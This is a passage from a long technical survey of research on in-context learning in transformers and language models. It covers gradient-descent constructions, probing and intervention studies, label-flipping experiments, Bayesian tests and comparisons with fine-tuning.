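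One step is enough here only because 0.4 happens to equal one divided by the mean squared input. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which come from the same line, the same layer would estimate a slope of 4 and output 12. The step size is part of the weights, so training has to produce a value that works well on average over the training tasks.

Later layers can take more steps of gradient descent if each layer also subtracts its step's prediction from every label. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives a slope of 0.5, and the labels shrink to 1.5 and 3. The next layer uses these as its labels and adds 0.375 to the slope. Two ordinary steps of gradient descent give the same total, 0.875.

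### Does training find this construction?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on linear functions of 10 variables, with 10 examples per prompt and new functions at every training step. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss, almost the same predictions and almost the same implied coefficients. Both also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

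The weights provided more direct evidence. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. For this one layer, there is good evidence for the strongest of the three claims.

This result is not very surprising, because a single attention layer without softmax has few alternatives. Its output is a sum of products of two entries from an example, multiplied by the query, and only a product of a label and an input changes sign when the target function does. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that one layer of linear attention cannot achieve a lower loss on such tasks than a gradient step does, so a layer that reaches its lowest possible loss almost has to implement one.

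Deeper networks have more freedom, and there the match with plain gradient descent breaks down. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several linear attention layers generally beat the same number of gradient steps. They could describe these networks with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. If the squared inputs sum to 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, $\gamma = 0.5$ reduces these sums to 0.25 and 0.09, and a tenfold difference becomes less than threefold. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, study gradient descent with the same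 kind of correction, which rescales directions before each step.

GD++ matched a trained two-layer network that used the same weights twice, but matching a network with five separate layers required tuning ten additional numbers. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also failed for the five-layer network, at least with the same simple rescaling. The five-layer match is weaker evidence than the one-layer match because it relies on these adjustable numbers, which were added after the plain version failed. The tuned version did, however, predict the network's behaviour on rescaled inputs quite well.

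The softmax is a further difficulty. In the example above, it would turn the scores 3 and 6 into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would output a weighted average of its contents. A single softmax layer did not match the performance of a gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' tests, and deeper softmax networks matched the construction less closely than linear ones did. *Softmax ≥ Linear* suggests that softmax transformers may instead classify by gradient descent on a kernel, a measure of similarity that replaces the product $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ in the formula. The exponential inside the softmax can serve as a kernel.

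### Which estimator does a trained transformer match?

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues worked with ordinary transformers, including the softmax and feed-forward networks. They showed that a transformer layer can copy entries between positions, multiply matrices, divide, and add scaled vectors, and they chained these operations into two algorithms for learning linear functions of $d$ variables. The first takes a gradient step on one example, using a fixed number of layers and vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d$. The second, exact ridge regression, keeps the inverse of a $d \times d$ matrix and updates it after each example, so its vectors must grow in length in proportion to $d^2$.

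Next they trained a 16-layer transformer on functions of 8 variables and measured how far its predictions were from those of several standard methods. Without noise, the transformer agreed closely with least squares at nearly every prompt length, with a squared difference below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one gradient step and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent all matched the transformer's predictions much less closely. The agreement with least squares held even with fewer than 8 examples, which are too few to determine the coefficients. When they added noise to the labels, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the amount of shrinkage that makes it Bayes-optimal.

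The best description changed with the size of the network. One gradient step was the closest match for a one-layer transformer, though not a good one. Ridge regression best fitted networks of two to four layers, even though the data contained no noise in any of these runs, and least squares best fitted those with eight or more. So a network too small to compute the best predictor can still behave like a weaker but recognisable one.

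We can't tell from these behavioural comparisons whether a deep transformer runs many gradient steps or updates a matrix inverse, since both lead to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also found a sign that trained networks don't follow their ridge construction exactly. With 8 variables, vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions, whereas a full $d \times d$ matrix has 64 entries. With 16 variables, length 32 was enough, whereas the matrix has 256 entries.

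They froze a transformer trained on functions of 4 variables and trained small networks, called probes, to read two quantities from its activations. These were the sum of labels times inputs, $X^\top Y$, which both algorithms use, and the least-squares coefficient vector. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the order in which either algorithm would compute them. As a control, they probed a transformer trained on one fixed coefficient vector. This transformer did not need to learn anything from its prompt, and the probes did significantly worse on it.

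The probes show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the transformer uses it. They also worked better when they were small non-linear networks, so they may have done part of the calculation themselves. Both gradient descent and ridge regression use $X^\top Y$, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

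### Known algorithms or fitted ones?

Looking for a textbook algorithm in the weights may be a mistake. In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) argue that training builds a new algorithm to fit the training tasks, and that this algorithm matches a known one only when the tasks are simple enough. They made three types of classification task, each with a known best learner. One learner compares the query with every example, another with the average of each class, and the third compresses all the examples into a single summary vector.

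Transformers trained on a single type of task performed about as well as the best learner for that type and drew the same boundaries between classes as that learner. A transformer trained on all three types did nearly as well on each as the learner designed for it. An obvious explanation is that the transformer stores the three learners and uses the examples to choose among them. Several earlier papers had described such behaviour as "algorithm selection".

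Wu and colleagues tested this with a fourth type of task, in which a point's label depends on whether it lies within a certain distance of the origin. They argue that none of the three learners can do better than guess on such tasks, so choosing between them shouldn't help. But the transformer's accuracy rose with more examples in the prompt, although it stayed below the best possible. They also shifted the inputs of the three familiar types. Accuracy fell, which shouldn't happen if the network runs the known learners exactly.

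This is good evidence against the idea that the network only stores exact copies of the three learners. It doesn't rule out approximate copies, which could also fail on shifted inputs, and the evidence comes entirely from predictions. The disagreement with the gradient-descent account is also smaller than it looks, because even the one-layer network had fitted its step size to the training inputs, and both that network and gradient descent with the same step size did worse on larger inputs. The network's procedure can accurately be described as either gradient descent or an algorithm fitted to the training tasks.

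### What the construction says about language models

Networks trained only on regression prompts are very different from language models trained on text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that earlier work showed only that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, which is not evidence that language models do. They examined LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and offered several arguments, some stronger than others.

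Their argument from the weights is the weakest. In a model of LLaMA's size, the construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the request and address matrices to zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, the construction isn't unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match. Rotating the coordinates that the requests and addresses share fills the matrices with non-zero entries but leaves every score unchanged.

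A better argument concerns the order of the examples. A gradient step on a batch gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions. Some versions of gradient descent do depend on order, such as Akyürek and colleagues' construction, which processes one example at a time. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared LLaMA with two order-dependent training methods, using 8 news-classification examples in 10 different orders. LLaMA's predictions from the prompt still varied significantly more across orders than those produced by the two training methods.

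They also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same few examples they had used in its prompt, and compared each version's ten most probable words. These two lists agreed less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The result was similar when they trained only one content matrix, where the construction keeps the starting model.

Together these tests make it very unlikely that in-context learning in LLaMA is equivalent to fine-tuning it on the prompt. They provide less evidence about gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the activations, like the slope in the example above, because that model need not correspond to any set of LLaMA's own weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible part of the network, and that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis. Still, the regression experiments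 are not a sufficient basis for a gradient-based account of language models, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

There is also an algebraic argument for the equivalence, but it doesn't show that a trained network learns by gradient descent. A gradient step changes a linear model by a sum of terms, each an error multiplied by an input. Linear attention also computes a sum of terms, each a content multiplied by an address, so we can always call the contents errors and describe the layer as a "gradient update". This description is informative only if the contents come from the gradient of some loss that measures how badly the current model fits the examples. We have to check that in the trained network, because rewriting the formula can't establish it.

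### Separate mechanisms for memorising and generalising

Experiments that alter a network's internal quantities give firmer evidence about its computation than comparisons of outputs do. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran such experiments on a small two-layer transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their tasks were Markov chains, systems that jump between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They fixed a list of chains with 10 states each and drew every training sequence from one chain on the list. The network had to predict the next state, so each state and the one after it form an input-output pair.

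In earlier work on this setting, transformers had moved between four strategies as the number of chains and the length of training changed:

| | Uses how often each state appears | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| General solution | Predicts common states | Predicts what has followed the current state so far |
| Memorising solution | Identifies the stored chain from the frequencies | Identifies the stored chain from the pairs |

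To find out how the network carries out each strategy, Gibson and colleagues took the vectors that pass between its parts, replaced them one at a time with their averages over many sequences, and measured how much the prediction changed. A connection is not part of the mechanism if replacing its vector makes little difference.

The general solution that uses pairs is an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, the first layer copies each state into the next position's vector, so the first B's vector also records that A came before it. In the second layer, the final A attends to the positions preceded by A, which hold B, C and B, and the network predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with 1/3. This procedure doesn't use the list of training chains, so it works on new ones.

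An induction head and a gradient step can perform the same arithmetic. If each state is represented by a vector with a single 1 in its own place, the product of two such vectors is 1 when the states match and 0 otherwise. The gradient-step formula then adds up everything that has followed A, which gives 2 for B and 1 for C, and dividing by the total gives the induction head's prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues also noticed the connection. When they put inputs and labels at separate positions, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each label next to its input, which is also how an induction head begins.

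The memorising solution that uses pairs works quite differently after the first layer. The network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector. The last feed-forward network combines it with the current state and produces the next-state probabilities that it has stored for that chain. In symbols,

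$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n),$$

where $\lambda$ turns a pair into a vector and $\psi$ does the final lookup.

They tested this account by taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence generated by another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, not the one that generated its input. This shows that the network uses the task vector to choose its answer, which a probe could not have shown. Further analysis suggested that the vector holds the probability of each stored chain given the sequence, the kind of information the memorising predictor for regression uses.

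The network went on to memorise the training chains when there were fewer than about 94, and formed an induction head when there were more. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which whichever mechanism becomes useful first takes over the prediction, leaving the other with little training signal. Slowing the learning of the induction head without changing the network's structure roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised the threshold tenfold. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never formed one during training, so the training tasks alone don't determine which procedure a network acquires.

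With somewhat more than 94 chains, the induction head formed first but later gave way to memorising. The switch came later when there were more chains. From how the delay grew, Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold, above which memorising never takes over because the network can't store that many chains. This is still an extrapolation, but it would support Raventós and colleagues' claim, disputed by Wurgaft and colleagues, that a real threshold exists.

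In these transformers, the general and memorising solutions are separate mechanisms that compete. Turnbull and Simon's account of regression, in which the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one, therefore describes them poorly. The difference may not be fundamental, because Gibson and colleagues found that in a simplified model the averaging mechanism can also produce the general solution if the network has the right proportions. A correct prediction on a new chain therefore doesn't prove that a network contains an induction head.

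*In-context Learning*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024), describes a similar intervention on language models by Eric Todd and colleagues, who use what they call function vectors. To make one, they average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over many prompts for the same task, such as giving antonyms, and add the averages together. When they insert the result into an unrelated context, the model tends to perform the task there without any examples. The effect appears in models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. A function vector resembles the task vector in the small transformer more than it resembles a gradient step, but it could represent either a function learned from the examples or one stored in training.

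### Does the network contain an optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimisation" for the case where a trained network itself runs an optimisation process, with its own objective that may differ from the training objective. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers are mesa-optimisers. This is true in a narrow sense, because training on prediction alone produced a one-layer network that takes a step to lower the squared error on the examples in its prompt.

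It is very weak evidence about objectives in any richer sense. The layer doesn't compute its loss, compare alternatives or check whether the step helped, and with the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) it would overshoot without reducing the error. We can also describe the layer completely without mentioning an objective, as a sum of labels weighted by similarity to the query. Its implied objective, to fit the examples, is close to the training objective of predicting the query and concerns nothing outside the prompt. A network that pursued a goal across different situations would need something more, such as a way to represent outcomes and choose between them. The regression experiments don't test for that, so they can neither show that language models have such goals nor rule it out.

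## Tests on language models: learning a new task or recognising a known one

Language models train on text that isn't divided into tasks, so nobody can write down the training task distribution, and often only the developer has access to the text. Suppose a model gets three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then labels a fourth correctly. It may have worked out the rule from the three examples, or it may have already learned to judge reviews during training, since the web has many reviews with ratings. In the second case, the examples would only indicate which learned task to perform.

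In regression, researchers can distinguish learning a new task from recognising a known one by testing the model on any coefficient vector outside the training list. For a language model, they have to invent tasks that can't appear in the training text or that contradict it.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), proposed a way for ordinary text to produce in-context learning. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, and they call whatever stays constant its concept. A model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept from the words so far. If $P$ is a prompt and $y$ a possible answer, the ideal prediction is an average over concepts $c$:

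$$p(y \mid P) = \sum_c p(c \mid P)\; p(y \mid P, c).$$

For the film reviews, one concept might be "reviews followed by their sentiment" and another "reviews followed by the film's genre". A single label such as "negative" practically rules out the second.

In Xie and colleagues' mathematical model, each concept is a set of probabilities for a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each step. A prompt differs from the training documents because it joins separate examples, with unlikely jumps between them. They proved that the predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, if the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh the jumps. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs on such documents, and these learned in context except when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

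Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also treat the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks and prove bounds on how many examples a prompt needs. They conclude that in this setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

That conclusion depends on the range of concepts the model can infer. If there are only a few, inferring the concept is task identification. But a model could also have learned a much broader concept, such as "each label means whatever the examples in this prompt make it mean". Inference within that concept would be learning in the full sense, just as ridge regression learns a function by Bayesian inference over every possible coefficient vector. The hidden-concept account is therefore compatible with both learning a new task and recognising a known one, and we need experiments to find out how broad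 a language model's range of concepts is.

### What changing the labels can reveal

Most of these experiments change the labels in the prompt. Suppose the examples are "A joy from start to finish" and "Dull and far too long", and the query is "I loved every minute". The table compares a model that only recognises the sentiment task with one that learns only from the labels it receives.

| Labels in the prompt | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from the labels alone |
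|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Positive |
| Random | Positive | Unreliable |
| Flipped: the joyful review is "negative" | Positive | Negative |
| Arbitrary: the joyful review is "foo", the dull one "bar" | A guess between foo and bar | Foo |

Tests with correct labels can't distinguish the two models, so ordinary accuracy scores provide little evidence on this question. The tests in the other rows can, but real models may combine stored knowledge with the labels, which would make the results harder to interpret.

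A Bayesian learner might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the normal meaning of the labels over the reversed one, and assume that 20% of labels are mistakes. Each flipped example then multiplies the odds of the reversed meaning by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After four flipped examples, the normal meaning is still about four times as likely as the reversed one. After six, the reversed meaning is about four times as likely. If the prompt instead holds 16 random labels, about half of them fit each meaning, and the learner keeps the normal meaning in roughly nine cases out of ten. The learner therefore mostly keeps the normal meaning when labels are random and switches after a run of flipped ones, although it uses every label in both cases.

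### Four studies with an apparent conflict

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks typically fell by no more than five percentage points with 16 examples. The result held across 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that correct labels are not required, and that the examples help mainly by showing which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. We would expect this from a model that recognises a known task.

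In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead, testing the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families. Small models ignored the flipped labels and kept to the usual meanings, while large ones overrode those meanings. In a blog post with the same title, Wei and Zhou (2023) report that accuracy fell from 90% to 22.5% for one large model, code-davinci-002, when every label was flipped. They scored the answers against the true labels, so on a two-way choice the model followed the flipped labels over three-quarters of the time. Large models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

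In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary symbols to measure task learning in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Accuracy from recognition alone was respectable but didn't improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both.

Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), in *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Learns Label Relationships*, examined the probabilities that models assign to answers, which are a more sensitive measure than accuracy. If random labels lower a model's probability for "positive" from 0.95 to 0.65, the labels have affected its prediction, but its answer and accuracy stay the same. The probabilities almost always depended on the labels. Models also learned from examples to identify who had written private messages between two of the researchers, messages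 that no training text could have contained. But the models had difficulty fully overcoming preferences from training, and gave some examples more weight than others.

Most of the conflict therefore comes from differences in method. Min and colleagues measured accuracy with a small number of random labels, and with so few, even a learner that uses every label may seem to ignore them. Flipped labels consistently contradict the usual meaning, so they provide much stronger evidence against it, and the larger models in Wei and colleagues' study used that evidence. Together, the four studies support a mixed account in which language models start with strong expectations about familiar tasks and revise them to an extent that depends on the model and the number of examples. Of the label changes, I find arbitrary labels the most informative, because stored knowledge of sentiment doesn't determine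 whether "foo" means positive.

Following the labels can be a disadvantage. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) argue from a simplified model of attention that smaller models are more robust to noise in the prompt than larger ones. Their experiments with LLaMA models supported this. If a few labels in a sentiment prompt are wrong by accident, a model that relies on its stored task may do better than one that learns the errors.

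### Copying an example or applying the rule

Altered labels can show that a model uses its examples, but not how it uses them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed prompts in which two ways of using the examples give different answers. Each prompt attaches invented endings to invented words, as here:

| Description and word | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
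| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

A model that combines the endings for "big" and "many" produces "wug-or-nak", while one that copies both endings from the "big one" example produces "wug-or-um". The endings change from prompt to prompt, so the model could not get either answer from a fixed mapping in its weights.

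Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models from the Pythia, OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. The models that preferred the correct answer could usually also write it without a list of options. Size did not explain the split, since the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied the answer while the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rule. More parameters may well help within one family, as Wei and colleagues found, but training seems to matter more across families.

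To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues stopped the answer position from attending to selected words. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending "-um" in the "big one" example changed the preference about twice as much as blocking the word "many" in the query. In the models that applied the rule, blocking "many" changed it several times as much as blocking "-um".

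When Yang and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the requested word with that of its alternative, the copying models switched to the corresponding form if the prompt already showed that combination, but rarely if they had to build it themselves. This suggests that the models were not simply failing to read the query.

Saved versions from the training of one model, OLMo-2-7B, reveal the order in which its abilities appeared:

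| Training text so far, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| Between 336 and 630 billion | The requested word gains more influence than the copied ending |
| About 1.5 trillion (1.8 trillion on a second set of prompts) | The choice among four combinations becomes better than guessing |
| About 3.6 trillion | The model writes the missing form without options |

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the earliest of these changes. The changes clearly followed the same order in two other series of saved models, OLMo-3 and Comma, but the order was less clear in some others. Yang and colleagues examined sixteen series, and eleven never reached the accuracy criterion, so training on more text does not reliably produce the ability within an ordinary training run.

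They then continued training small models to find out what kind of text produces it. Passages that define a term and later use it had no effect, even after a billion tokens. Penalising the attention heads that promoted copying didn't help either. The model attended less to the copied ending but still couldn't write the correct form. Synthetic documents that define endings and then require the reader to use them did work. When these made up 3% of the training text for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. By then the model also wrote the exact missing form 56% of the time, and it later did so almost always.

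In a smaller model, this worked equally well when the documents showed every requested combination on another word. So the model needed practice only at answering queries from mappings that hold for a single document, not at producing unseen combinations.

Yang and colleagues made another kind of training text by having a language model rewrite real passages as short exercises that define a label or rule and then pose a question that depends on it. Training on these exercises raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on one unseen dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third. It also raised accuracy with exchanged labels, the condition that small models had failed in Wei and colleagues' tests, but did not change performance on the invented-endings task. The synthetic documents did not improve performance on other tests of combining rules.

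These results fit the regression experiments, where the training tasks determined which procedure a network acquired. They also make it harder to classify what the model does as either learning or recognition. The endings are new in every prompt, but attaching an ending to a word is a familiar operation in text, so a model can use a procedure acquired in training and get only the mapping from the prompt. The evidence is limited to one kind of task and to openly released models, the newest from families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The interventions required access to the weights, which the developers of the largest commercial models of 2026 do not give.

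### Formal tasks in unfamiliar alphabets

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tried to limit the help from stored knowledge by using artificial strings. Nine tasks included finding a fixed pattern in a string, deciding whether one string is another in reverse, and checking whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The prompts held up to 100 examples, and each of four models made 1.89 million predictions. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly should score about 95%.

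The table gives percentages of correct answers for some of the tasks, each with its best prompt. The last column is for conventional methods such as decision trees and small neural networks.

| Task | Average over models | Best single model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Verify a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Parity of a whole string | 80 | 90 | 95 |
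| Check operations on a stack | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Solve a maze | 63 | 70 | not tested |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16 | 20 | not tested |

Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was usually highest with 50 to 100. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but came close to that of normal prompts once there were many examples. This is good evidence that the models can work out a task from examples alone, because random words can't identify a task the models already know.

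But the rising accuracy overstates the amount of learning. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. With only two examples and no instructions, average accuracy on parity was 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement must come from learning how to format an answer. The comparison with conventional methods, however, understates the models' learning, because those methods trained on 2,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained.

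Accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples. It fell about three and a half times as steeply with prompts that made the model write out intermediate steps as with prompts containing only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning, but not robust. The evidence supports this, though the standard is demanding because it requires a learner to succeed on any distribution of inputs. The classical guarantees for single-target learning cover only the distribution that supplied the sample. The conventional methods De Wynter tested also did worse on shifted inputs in every task except parity, so this weakness does not distinguish in-context learning from ordinary training.

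The order of the examples made little difference here, although Shen and colleagues had found that LLaMA's predictions varied considerably with the order of 8 examples. The results could differ because of the models and tasks, or because there were more examples here and each one therefore mattered less.

Unfamiliar strings also don't make a task new. Parity, stacks and paths through graphs appear in many textbooks, so a model given a description of parity can apply a rule it already knows. This is much easier than the task on which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers failed, because those transformers had to discover which bits counted. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps by default, but expects them to do better while remaining sensitive to changes in the inputs. That prediction still needs testing on current models.

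### Does a language model update like a Bayesian learner?

If in-context learning is inference about a hidden concept, the model's predictions must satisfy certain rules of probability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one of them, the martingale property. It applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated flips of the same coin. A learner can't gain information about the coin from flips it made up itself, so its prediction for a flip far ahead must equal its prediction for the next one.

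We can check this for a Bayesian learner that begins with no preference about the coin's bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After a single head, that is 2/3. Now let it generate the next flip from its own prediction. With probability 2/3 it gets another head and raises the probability to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it gets a tail and lowers it to 1/2. The average is

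$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3},$$

the same as before.

Falck and colleagues gave language models such a sequence, had them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian learner. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts that recorded whether each patient had a symptom and a disease.

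Falck and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as it sees more data. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few coin flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer. They suggest that later training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips.

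A nearly Bayesian model could still fail over long continuations. If it has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it will do so in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the continuations fairly short and removing outliers, so the failures on short continuations are the stronger evidence.

They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. I think the results falsify only the narrower claim that these models treat the examples as interchangeable draws from one source. Order matters in almost all text, and a Bayesian learner that expected the coin to change partway through would fail the same test. The failure is still a serious problem for anyone using a language model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, where order should make no difference.

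Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, accept that transformers violate the martingale property, but argue that they can still reach the best performance information theory allows when averaged over the possible orders of the examples. The two positions are compatible because errors that depend on order can cancel in an average. But a user normally supplies the examples in one order, and the result for the average doesn't guarantee the accuracy of that single prediction. Raventós and colleagues used "Bayesian" to mean matching the best predictor for a particular list of training tasks, and neither group in this dispute uses the word that way.

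### A wider range of learned adaptation

The loose sense of in-context learning that Lampinen and colleagues proposed covers more than learning from labelled pairs, and some of the other abilities it includes bear directly on whether a model is learning a task or recognising one. For example, models can improve at mathematics when the prompt contains other problems without solutions. These problems provide no answers to learn from, so they presumably help the model recognise what kind of work to do, much as reviews with random labels do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that answers may be strictly necessary only when a task is truly new.

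When a prompt presents several related tasks in a row, models learn the later ones faster than the earlier ones. They seem to pick up what the tasks have in common as well as the tasks themselves, which is harder to describe as only recognising a known task.

On this view, a test of in-context learning should vary three things: the information a model has to learn, the form in which it arrives, and the use the model must make of it. A model might learn an invented ending from examples but not from a written rule, or apply it to a new word but fail to explain it. Experiments with labelled pairs vary only the information. The proposal helps identify what researchers haven't tested, but it doesn't establish that one mechanism underlies the whole range of in-context learning. Yang and colleagues' training results give some reason to doubt that one does, because practice at using a prompt in one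 way did little to improve using it in another.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A correct answer on a supposedly new task shows learning only if the task is new to the model. It may not be new if test material has leaked into the training text, which researchers call contamination. Asking a model which of two people wrote a private message avoids this problem as long as the messages are unpublished. But the training text may still include a great deal about how to tell writers' styles apart, in which case the model has to learn only how these two writers differ.

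How new a task is to a language model is a matter of degree, and closed training data make it hard to judge. In the regression experiments, researchers could measure how far a test vector lay from the nearest training vector. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a commercial language model, and even with the full training text it would be hard to decide how similar two tasks are. Open models such as OLMo at least let researchers search the training text and track how an ability develops during training.

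Many prompts also allow several explanations of the same correct answer. A model could label a review "foo" because it has inferred that "foo" means positive, or because it has copied the label of an example that resembles the query, much as an induction head would. Adding examples won't distinguish these explanations unless they predict different answers, as they did with the invented endings. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) combined behavioural tests with an analysis of the models' internal workings, and concluded that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

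## The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

A pretrained language model can learn a task from examples in two ways. When the examples are in the prompt, the model uses whatever learning procedure it acquired in training. Fine-tuning the model on the examples is single-target learning that starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language. Both methods can use the same model and the same examples, so comparing them is the most direct way to see how the two kinds of learning differ.

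### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning has to use the same model for both. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach and colleagues pointed out that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes, so nobody could tell whether fine-tuning itself made models generalise worse. They compared the two methods in the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of text. Given 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model of 30 billion parameters did about as well from its prompt as a fine-tuned model of 6.7 billion. At most model sizes, fine-tuning did better.

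A fair comparison also has to give both routes the same data and use it well in each. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that gave the two routes different numbers of examples, or that found in-context learning better than fine-tuning when they fine-tuned for a single pass through the data. Even with the same data, exposure differs, because fine-tuning usually goes through the examples many times and a prompt normally lists them once.

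The test items have to be the same for every model and equally new to each. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that one model from 2024 had already seen items from MNLI, a public set of sentence pairs from 2018, because it did much better than the others whether the examples were in the prompt or in the weights.

Measuring whether a model has learned the rules is harder, because its loss can fall for other reasons. If the examples are strings of digits, a prompt full of them raises the probability of any further digits, including strings that break the rules. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare the loss on correct strings with the loss on incorrect ones under identical conditions. They don't try to equalise computation, because fine-tuning needs a lot of it during training, while prompting needs a lot at every use.

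### One function, learned both ways

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a known target function. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated here as a point on a grid. A straight line divides the grid into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, with the same order in both cases.

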